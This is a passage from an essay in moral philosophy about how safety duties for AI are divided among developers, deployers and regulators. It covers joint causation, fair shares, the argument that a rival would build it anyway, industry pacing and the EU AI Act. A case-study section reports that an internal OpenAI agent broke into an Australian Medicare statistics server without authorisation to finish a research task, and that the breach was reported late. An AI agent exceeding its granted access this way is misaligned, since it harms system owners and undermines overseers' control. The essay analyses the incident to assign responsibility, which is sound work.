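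The property company could make the same calculation. Its filter also prevents 4.5 points of harm that the other two safeguards would miss, and the figure for the regulator's inspections is 0.5. With the developer's 4.5, these figures add up to 9.5, although the three safeguards together prevent 99.5. If all three parties stopped because each was adding so little, all the harm would come back.

The developer has a better argument if we include costs. Suppose the dangerous cases would do 100 units of harm if nobody took precautions, and that the developer's safeguard and the property company's filter cost 5 units each. The developer would be spending 5 units to prevent 90 if its safeguard were the only one, but with the other two in place it is spending 5 to prevent 4.5, which looks like a waste. The next table shows the total of the remaining harm and what the developer and deployer spend,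 assuming the regulator carries on as before.

| Harm plus spending | Deployer's filter works | Deployer has no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its safeguard | 10.5 | 10 |
| Developer drops its safeguard | 10 | 50 |

By dropping the safeguard, the developer gains half a unit if the filter works and loses 40 units if there isn't one. It should therefore keep the safeguard unless it is almost 99 per cent sure that a working filter is in place. It could hardly be that sure from a clause in a contract. It would probably have to test the filter itself, which also costs money.

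If both companies were sure of each other's work, they could save the half unit by agreeing which of them would stop. Without that agreement, both might stop, each relying on the other, and half of the dangerous cases would get through.

### When one safeguard depends on another

Real safeguards are rarely independent. The property company can write a better filter if the developer tells it which messages the model handles badly, and the regulator's inspectors can better choose what to check if they have the developer's test results. Suppose that without this information the filter stops only 30 per cent of dangerous cases and the inspectors only 10 per cent.

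If the developer drops its safeguard and also shares nothing, 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, of the dangerous cases get through, which is 126 times as many as when all three parties do their work. If it finds the model's faults and tells everyone about them but repairs none, 5 per cent get through, or ten times as many. If it keeps its safeguard but shares nothing, 6.3 per cent get through. In this example, then, a developer puts tenants in more danger by keeping its findings secret than by leaving the faults unrepaired.

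I chose these numbers for illustration, and real differences could be much smaller. But whenever other people's checks depend on what a developer discloses, we can't measure the developer's contribution by assuming that those checks would work just as well without it. The developer also can't cite the deployer's 90 per cent as a reason to do less if the deployer would manage only 30 per cent without its help.

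Safeguards can also fail together because they miss the same cases. Suppose the developer's tests and the property company's filter both look for the word "gas", and both miss the tenant who writes that her kitchen smells of rotten eggs. If the filter misses exactly the cases that the developer misses, the two together stop 90 per cent of dangerous cases instead of 99. The developer could then drop its safeguard without putting anyone in more danger, because the filter would catch everything the safeguard had caught. That counts in favour of letting the developer stop, but it would be better still if the developer spent the same money on detecting the cases that both safeguards miss.

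### What each party can say when all of them fail

In the gas case, any one of the missing precautions would have prevented the explosion. The developer therefore can't claim that its own test would have made no difference, even though somebody else could also have saved the tenant. The same is true of the property company and the regulator.

Other harms can be prevented only if several parties act. Suppose a building's tenants will be safe from carbon monoxide only if the property company installs sensors and the developer trains the model to respond to the readings. Neither does its part, and a tenant dies. Each can truthfully say that its part would have been useless without the other's. If this excused them both, nobody would have done wrong, even though together they could easily have saved her.

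Parfit discussed a similar puzzle, in which two people shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter changes whether the victim dies. Parfit held that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. We can treat the two companies' omissions the same way, since the tenant would have lived if both had acted differently.

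The strength of the developer's excuse depends on what it was prepared to do. If it offered to train the model and the property company refused to buy sensors, the developer has a good excuse for not doing the training. It might still have to make the assistant tell people with headaches to get out and phone for help, since that requires no sensors. If it never raised the subject, it is only guessing that the property company would have refused, and the property company may be making the same guess about the developer.

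### An abundance of responsibility

Some philosophers worry that AI will produce responsibility gaps, in which a system harms someone and nobody had enough control or foresight to be responsible. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that the real difficulty is instead that far too many people will be responsible.

Kiener is concerned with responsibility in the sense of answerability. He argues that someone must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she wasn't at fault. He adapts a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Even if the driver took every possible care, he can't just tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation of what happened, even if he can say only that he did his best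 and failed.

Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on persists as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today ought to take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. For the driver who hit the child, the next best thing includes answering to the family.

Many people can contribute to the harm an AI system causes. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds the car up when the sensors detect a clear road, but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for one. Its owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Different software or different tyres would have prevented the crash, and Kiener thinks both Carol and Dan must answer for it. He says the same about a version in which Carol's software and Dan's settings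 would each have caused the crash alone. In support he quotes Michael Zimmerman, who denied that responsibility is "to be cut up, like a pie", with smaller slices as more people join in. Other people's wrongdoing doesn't excuse our own, so it is no reason to hold us less responsible.

The gas explosion resembles the crash in the fog, since it took all the failures to cause it. The missing sensors and the missing training are more like the version of the crash in which either cause was enough. Kiener leaves open in which kind of case people are more responsible, because that depends on what causation is. If causing something means making a difference to it, Carol and Dan are more responsible for the crash in the fog, which either could have prevented. If it means transferring energy, they are more responsible when each of them did enough to cause the crash alone. They have to answer for the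 crash in both cases, because Kiener holds that a person either is answerable or isn't, though the obligation to answer may be stronger for some people than for others.

Kiener does let people off when their fault never took effect. In a further version, Dan's settings make the car speed up, and if they hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same. The backup never came into operation, so only Dan has to answer. This is useful against the common defence that a warning would have changed nothing. Suppose a developer hides a fault from the property company and later learns that the company throws away all such warnings unread. The developer still has to explain its silence, because the company's habit had no effect this time.

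This argument has limits. Kiener expressly sidesteps the problems that omissions raise for his view of causation, so we would need a further argument to hold a regulator answerable for a rule it never wrote. The test that Porter and colleagues use may help, since a missing rule can be a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for an explosion. Kiener also assumes, without trying to prove it, that everyone involved in developing and using AI has an obligation to guard against harm. And an obligation to explain oneself after a harm is much lighter than an obligation to prevent it. But Zimmerman's point that another culprit is no excuse after the explosion also applies to the duty to prevent one. A developer is not excused from taking a precaution because others share that duty, unless one of them is actually doing something that makes the precaution unnecessary.

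Kiener recognises that an abundance of responsibility creates a practical problem. We can't call every engineer, tester, consultant and user to account, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. His solution is for someone suitably placed to take responsibility voluntarily, which lets others hold that person answerable without injustice. He also allows that it may be appropriate to approach the most responsible people first, so we may not always have to wait for a volunteer. If a developer made the decisions that mattered most, starting with the developer isn't arbitrary, even if others will have to answer later. The law of joint liability deals with a similar problem when a victim sues one of several wrongdoers.

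### Companies and states

The best-known official statement that a company's responsibility doesn't depend on the state's is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states must protect people against abuses by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. According to the commentary on Principle 11, companies must respect human rights whether or not states are able or willing to meet their own obligations, and this responsibility is in addition to any duty to obey national law.

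Under the commentary, a company's responsibility does not reduce the state's obligations either. Even if the developer tests its model thoroughly, the regulator still has its own duties on gas safety.

Under Principle 13, a company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses through its own activities. It should also try to prevent abuses directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it didn't contribute to them. So a developer whose customer uses a model to turn away tenants of a particular religion can't simply reply that the customer made the decision. How much the developer should do depends partly on its leverage, meaning its power to change what the customer does. The developer might be able to threaten a small landlord with the loss of the service, but have very little influence over a government department.

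The Principles don't bind companies legally, and Ruggie meant them to describe what societies already expect of business. For a developer that rejects this expectation, the risk-creation view offers a better argument than the Principles do. The Principles also apply to all companies, so under them the property company has the same independent responsibility as the developer. They therefore support the independence claim well, but they don't show that developers have any duty other companies lack.

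A developer can also be responsible whatever the state does without always having to do the same work. Companies are supposed to carry out due diligence, which means finding out how their activities might harm people, acting on what they find and checking whether it worked. If a competent regulator has already tested the model on gas leaks, the developer can presumably begin by reading the results, but it would be failing in its responsibility if it never asked for them.

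### The case for giving the job to one party

Goodin argues that people often fulfill a general duty better by dividing it up and assigning the parts, so he would object to a rule that everyone must do everything. Hospital patients, for example, get better care if each has a particular doctor than if every doctor divides his time equally among all the patients. A doctor who saw hundreds of patients for a minute each would learn very little about any of them.

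The same could happen with safety tests. Suppose the developer, the property company and the regulator can each afford one thorough test, and each test finds 90 per cent of the faults of one type. If all three test for bad advice about gas in the same way, they may find little more than one would alone, and nobody will look for bad advice about carbon monoxide or faulty wiring. If they each test for a different danger, they will find 90 per cent of the faults of each type for the same money.

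Duplication can also make people careless, since an inspector who knows that two others will check the same model may not look very hard. The earlier calculation assumed that both safeguards worked as well as they should, and the second still cost slightly more than the harm it prevented. If the second safeguard also made the first less effective, it might do more harm than good.

This is a strong argument, and we accept it in ordinary life. A British landlord must have a registered engineer check her gas boilers every year, and nobody thinks she should check them again herself, which she would probably do badly. She has done what she owed her tenants by hiring the engineer, as long as she has no reason to think that he is incompetent or never came.

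A developer could be relieved of testing in the same way, but only if someone else has actually taken on the job. Porter and colleagues want the duties of a role to be achievable and described as clearly as possible. A contract that made the property company responsible for "all safety matters" without giving it access to the developer's test results would meet neither standard. The developer would also need a way to check whether the tests were still taking place. Otherwise it would be relying on the deployer with much less than 99 per cent confidence.

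Some tasks are also hard to delegate. The landlord can have an engineer check the boiler, but she still has to let him into the building and tell him about the smell she noticed from a pipe last week. Similarly, a developer that hands its testing to a regulator still has to give the regulator access, disclose the faults it already knows about, and make repairs. It may even have to disclose more than before, because the regulator starts out knowing less about the model than the developer's own staff.

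Goodin traces special duties back to general ones, so he doesn't think assigning a duty ends everyone else's interest in it. He regards refugees, whom no state has agreed to protect, as the residual responsibility of all states. By the same reasoning, a test that nobody has been assigned, such as the one for carbon monoxide, still falls under the general duty.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health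 and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare statistics website and found a way to make the server run its commands without a password.

The damage was small. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent opened both public and non-public files, but the portal contained no sensitive information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics and called the impact "relatively minor", as Xinhua reported in *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Both Marles and Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, were much more critical of how long OpenAI took to report the incident.

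OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of the company's training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company knew about it. It sent the message to an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

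The developer and the operator were the same company in this case, so there was no separate deployer to share the work or the blame. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model and was running the agent during internal training and evaluation. The other parties that could have helped were the website's owner and the Australian government as a rule-maker.

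| Party | What it could have done before the breach | What it could have done afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as developer | Train and test the agent not to break into systems to finish a task | Look for similar behaviour in its other models |
| OpenAI, as operator | Keep the agent away from live government websites, or stop it after its first attempt to get non-public data | Find the breach sooner and contact the agency's security staff directly |
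| Services Australia | Find and repair the flaw in the portal | Detect the intrusion itself, read the email on the day and pass on the news faster |
| The Australian government | Require developers to report such incidents promptly | Have a plan for telling the right officials |

Either OpenAI or Services Australia could have prevented the break-in on its own. The agent's failure at the Institute of Health and Welfare suggests that a website's own defences can be enough. So the agency can't say that a repair would have made no difference, and OpenAI can't say that about containing the agent. The government's general advice to its agencies, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* on advanced AI, warns that such systems increase the risks from known vulnerabilities, old technology and poor security habits.

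OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points towards the same division of duties. It proposes that governments require developers, the services that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. By that standard, OpenAI had to secure its agent and Services Australia had to secure its portal, and neither could do less because the other also had a duty. OpenAI both trained and ran the agent, so it had the separate duties of a developer and a deployer. A company in this position may need to take more care, because it controls two safeguards that would normally check each other. If the people who train the agent and the people who run it both assume that it will stay off other people's servers, neither group will monitor whether it does.

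The late report is a clearer example of a safeguard that depends on the developer. Services Australia might have discovered the intrusion from its own records, but evidently didn't. By 12 August, OpenAI knew that anyone could send commands to a government server without a password, but the people who could repair the server were unaware of this. A criminal who found the same flaw in the four weeks that followed could have used it.

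An outside researcher who notices a flaw can reasonably just email the agency's address for security tips. OpenAI had more reason to make sure that someone had received its message, because its own agent had already used the flaw to read files it had no right to read. The company has since apologised and, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, accepted that it should have done more to notify the government promptly.

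The government's slowness was a separate failure. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks, but had not designed them to recognise and handle a new type of incident like this one. Neither failure reduces the other. If officials had acted on the email within the hour, the prime minister's office would have heard nine days earlier, but OpenAI would still have taken 83 days to send it.

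Companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report after such incidents, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. PM&C recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines, since developers can see more of their models' capabilities and behaviour than anyone else. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), this did not create a new duty to report. With a reporting rule, the government could name the office that receives reports and set a time for reading them, and OpenAI would not have had to work out whom to contact. Finding the breach would still have depended on OpenAI searching its own records.

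## What developers owe when others fail to act or a rival would build it anyway

Philosophers disagree about whether the developer in the gas case had to do more because the regulator and the property company weren't doing their jobs.

### Fair shares

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the legal philosopher Liam Murphy argued that beneficence, the duty to make other people's lives go better, is a shared project in which nobody has to do more than a fair share. On his view, the most anyone must sacrifice is what they would have to if everyone did their part. Suppose ten people could end a food shortage by giving £100 each, but five give nothing. The other five still owe only £100 each, even though they could end the shortage by giving £200 each.

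Murphy limited how much people must sacrifice, but when others fail to do their part, people may still have to change what they contribute. If the five who gave nothing were supposed to pay for food and the rest for cooking pots, the rest should probably spend their £100 on food instead.

David Miller, whose account of capacity supported the competence view, reached a similar conclusion in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011). He thought justice requires people to do their fair share, and that those who don't do theirs remain responsible for what they leave undone. Someone who does more than their share may be acting well, but justice doesn't require it.

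The usual counterexample to Murphy's principle involves two adults at a pond where two children are drowning. Each adult could easily save one child, but one of them walks away. The principle seems to allow the other to pull out one child and go home. Murphy recognised the problem and suggested that we are appalled by such a person's callousness, not by a failure of duty. That is hard to accept, because most of us would tell her to go back for the second child and would mean that she had a duty to.

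Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), argues that people who owe help should settle questions of fairness among themselves, without reducing what they owe to those who need it. The second child has no part in the adults' dispute over whose turn it is. Zofia Stemplowska also defends a duty to take up the slack in *Doing More Than One's Fair Share* (2016). The adult who goes back in has a fair complaint against the one who left, and perhaps he should pay for her ruined clothes, but she can raise this after rescuing the child.

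Karnein and Stemplowska seem right about the pond, where the extra rescue requires so little of the rescuer. Murphy's worry is more serious when others leave much more of the work undone. If twenty children were drowning and nineteen of twenty adults walked away, the remaining adult could not have a duty to keep rescuing children until she herself drowned. We can accept that she must do more than one-twentieth of the work and still think her duty has a limit.

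### Dangers of one's own making

All four philosophers are mainly concerned with people who have to help others. The adults at the pond didn't push the children in. If one of them had, nobody would accept the other adult's failure to save his share as a reason for her to stop after saving one child.

A driver on an unlit road is in a similar position. The council should have repaired the street lights, but until it does, he has to drive more slowly. He can't drive at the speed that would be safe with working lights and leave the council responsible for the added risk. His duty is to avoid exposing people to unreasonable danger, and how much care this takes depends partly on what others have neglected. On the risk-creation view, a developer has the same sort of duty.

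Suppose a model would cause 100 units of expected harm a year without precautions, and that 5 units is the most anyone could reasonably impose on the public. If the deployers' filters stop 80 per cent of the harm that reaches them, the developer has to prevent 75 units itself, because the filters will reduce the remaining 25 to 5. If no deployer installs a filter, the developer has to prevent 95. If it can't do that at a price it can afford, it can restrict what the model answers or take the model off the market.

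This is unfair to the developer, which has to make up for the deployers' laziness. But it can charge the deployers more, require them by contract to use filters, or refuse to supply them. The tenants have no such options, so leaving the extra danger with them would be worse.

The developer's duty to control its own model doesn't extend to everything a regulator neglects. If the regulator has no laboratory, rivals' models also go untested, but this developer didn't create the dangers in those models. Testing them would be helping, so the disagreement between Murphy and Karnein matters here. A developer might have to share a cheap test it has already written, but it would hardly have to spend half its budget inspecting other companies' products.

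### If we don't, someone else will

Developers also appeal to what their rivals would do. The replaceability argument, applied to a dangerous model, goes like this:

1. If this developer doesn't release the model, a rival will release one that is at least as dangerous.
2. The public will therefore suffer just as much harm if the developer holds back.
3. A developer has a duty to hold back only if doing so would reduce harm.
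4. The developer therefore has no duty to hold back.

Häggström lists this thinking among the reasons companies keep building systems whose risks their own leaders have described. He illustrates it with a 2019 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström replies that explaining behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it.

Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people at lunchtime, and each steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover thought it absurd that this could excuse the bandits. He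 proposed that when many tiny contributions add up to a harm, we should count each as a fraction of the total, even if nobody could perceive it. Each bandit is then responsible for a hundredth of the hunger, which equals one whole lunch, the same as the week before.

This answers a developer that says its own contribution is too small to matter. The replaceability argument is different, because it is about a contribution that someone else would make if the developer didn't. Suppose another bandit is waiting outside the village to replace any bandit who drops out. If a bandit goes home, the villagers still lose all their beans.

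Glover did not dismiss the excuse in such cases, but he thought people who use it tend to ignore side effects. One person's refusal may encourage others to refuse, and someone who agrees once may find it easier to agree again. These effects are likely to be large when only a few developers lead the field and watch one another closely.

The rival's model will usually also arrive later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That could give banks time to fix the flaws that a model good at hacking would exploit. The rival may also be hurrying because it expects this developer to release. If two companies each justify their haste by pointing to the other, both may be right about what the other will do, but only because neither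 has stopped.

### Who does the wrong

Suppose a rival really would release an equally dangerous model on the same day, so the developer can't prevent any injuries to tenants by holding back. Premise 3 assumes that releasing the model could be wrong only if holding back would prevent injuries. But Howard-Snyder's torturer Franz acted wrongly even though Hans was ready to replace him. Likewise, a tenant whom the developer's model injures has a complaint against the developer that she doesn't have against the rival, which merely would have injured her.

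Glover found the opposite of the replaceability argument in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which urged people not to take part in a lie even if the lie goes on to rule the world. He rejected the strict version of this principle because someone who followed it would avoid doing wrong herself however many people suffered as a result. We can agree with him and still think that a company needs a much better reason for endangering people than for failing to stop another company from doing so.

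A consequentialist will accept premise 3, so any objection she has to the release must rest on the facts. If a rival would do the same thing at the same time, with no side effects, she has no objection. She might still want a law against it, since a law would restrain the rival too.

Individual engineers have a stronger case that they are replaceable. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) describe engineers who find that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. If they complain, the company may ignore them or threaten to replace them. Strümke and colleagues argue that a binding professional code, like those in medicine, would help because a replacement bound by the same code would probably refuse the work too. They note that companies face a similar dilemma, since one that acts alone may lose ground to its competitors. They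 think the solution starts with the engineers, because no company can compete by doing unethical work if no engineer will do it.

That would require engineers in every country with an AI industry to follow the professional code. It also assumes that the replacement would be a person. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, and a model doesn't belong to a profession. Engineers who refuse may therefore be easier to replace than they were in 2021, at least for routine work.

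### The careful developer

Some developers claim that abstaining would make things worse, because less careful rivals would take their place. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar case. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but badly needs a job, can get one at a laboratory that develops them. If he turns it down, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research much more zealously. Williams thought utilitarians would have to tell George to accept, and doubted that the matter was so simple.

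Anthropic makes a similar case for its own existence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would have been without Anthropic, by developing safety methods that others could adopt and by showing that careful practices were compatible with commercial success. For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

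Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate. Häggström's short history of the industry supports part of this objection, since each new company was meant to be a better alternative but also added a competitor. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI.

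Whether a careful developer reduces total harm depends on whether its safer products and its influence on rivals outweigh the effects of added competition. Suppose AI would do 100 units of harm if the developer stayed out of the market. If it enters, it takes 40 per cent of the market from its rivals and does half as much harm per customer, and its example leads the rivals to cut their own harm per customer by a tenth. Its models then do 20 units of harm and its rivals' models do 54, for a total of 74. But if the extra competition makes every developer hurry, and this raises all harm by more than about 35 per cent, the total exceeds 100 and the company has made things worse. Nobody knows the real figures, and the company has a financial interest in believing the favourable ones.

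Even if the claim is true, it is a poor excuse for any particular risky release. George can justify taking the job only by doing it less zealously than the other candidate would. If he works as hard as he can because a rival laboratory is catching up, he loses that justification. Likewise, a developer that enters the race because it will be more careful than others has given itself a reason to accept some commercial losses when care requires them.

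### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Nine months before the announcement, the company had dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, which would give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

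The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though he thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic was postponing one training run while its other research continued. The company also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this wait to matter more if Anthropic continues the practice as AI takes over more of the research.

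| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

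These estimates are very uncertain, and the estimate for the longest wait generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. But if the estimates are roughly right, a supporter of the replaceability argument can say that Anthropic has given up six weeks in a close race for two or three days of extra safety.

The value of those days depends on what people need them for. Glover thought his rule about dividing up a harm did not apply when nothing happens below a sharp threshold, as when a candidate who is already winning gets one more vote. Three days will almost certainly not be enough if researchers need another two years to learn how to control a very capable model, but they do give researchers time to repair a few more faults on a long list. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years. At three days for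 every six weeks, postponing dangerous capabilities by a year would take about 120 six-week delays, or fourteen years of waiting.

However, the estimate covers only one reason for the delay. Anthropic also wanted to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its behaviour. If a company hasn't secured a model, thieves could copy it and use it however they liked, and the company would have helped create that danger even if its rivals were just as careless. So a developer may have to wait until its own model is safe enough, even if waiting slows no one else down. The replaceability argument is much stronger against a duty to slow the whole industry, which no company can do alone.

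### When no company can do it alone

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to release a powerful model now or wait for better safeguards. If both wait, neither has to rush, and both make slightly more money than if both release now.

| Decision | Harm to the public | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go ahead | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Only A waits | 95 | 2 | 15 |
| Only B waits | 95 | 15 | 2 |
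| Both wait | 40 | 12 | 12 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both do better if both wait than if both go ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies. If A waits alone, it gives up 8 units of profit and prevents only 5 units of harm. If it persuades B to wait too, they prevent 60. If A could spend 1 unit seeking an agreement that had a one in twenty chance of success, the expected reduction in harm would be 3 units, so the attempt would be worth making even though it would probably fail.

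A has no duty to slow the industry by itself, because it can't. But it can make proposals, support legislation and let outsiders check what it does. Someone who can't lift a fallen tree off an injured walker alone should shout for help rather than walk on. A duty that one company can't fulfil alone can therefore become a duty to look for others who will join in. Where other companies create the danger, this is still a duty to help, so there must be some limit to how much A must sacrifice to fulfil it.

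Developers have begun to do some of this. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. He left shared limits on the rate of progress to a later step that companies would have to take together, and agreement with authoritarian governments to a separate step. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as confidence in those safeguards grew.

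Calling for an agreement is much easier than keeping one. When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*) that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. Since we can't see a company's motives, we can judge its sincerity by whether it accepts inspections before its rivals do and supports laws that would cost it money. Anthropic's invitation to outside evaluators is some evidence of sincerity by this standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

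### The antitrust suit

An agreement between rivals to slow down may also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, which would leave customers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The suit focuses on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

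The plaintiffs are right that when both developers wait, they make more money and their customers wait longer for a better product. The table of profits leaves out the effect on customers. Companies have often given good reasons for agreements that mainly benefited themselves, so a court can't simply take the developers' word that this one is about safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it.

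But according to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. So even if the plaintiffs win, a developer could delay its own model and lobby for a law that binds its rivals. Such a law would also answer part of Karpf's objection, since elected politicians would set the limits.

It may be a long time before there is such a law. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety, while Altman said that companies didn't need to wait for one before starting work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies. If a developer has seriously tried to get a law passed and Congress refuses, the developer has not failed in its duty, but it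 has to keep trying when circumstances change, as they might after an accident or an election.

Lifland would ask for more than lobbying, because he thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Under this plan, the pause should begin even though rivals currently refuse to stop, but what they do affects how long it should last.

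The two companies' leaders have also set limits that don't depend on an agreement. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Neither company makes an exception for when a rival is about to go ahead. If they mean what they say, they reject the replaceability argument in the case where a rival could do the most harm.

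## How the law divides safety duties between developers and others

A company can set limits for itself, but it takes a law to bind its rivals too. Legislators and judges have to decide who must test a model, who must report its faults and who pays when it injures someone. Their decisions don't prove what anyone morally owes, since a legislature may make developers pay because they have money, or spare them because they lobbied well. But the law is still useful to study, because lawyers have long experience dividing duties among people who could all have prevented the same harm.

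### Duties by role in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives companies different duties depending on what they supply. The provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, must keep records of how it trained and tested the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do.

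Providers of the most capable models have further duties because these models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must test how the model behaves when people try to misuse it, reduce any large-scale risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The European Commission can also add models on other grounds. Systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities, however people use it, so it can arise before the model has a deployer.

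High-risk systems are a separate category, defined mainly by how they are used. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if the model inside it is fairly weak. Its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, write instructions, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight and monitor the system. If it becomes dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider.

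The gas case probably falls outside this category. The Act covers safety components used in running the gas supply, but a landlord's repair line is unlikely to count as one. The supplier of the tenants' assistant would then have few duties under the Act beyond making sure tenants know they are talking to a machine. The developer would still have its duties as a model provider, but none of them specifically requires it to test the model on household emergencies.

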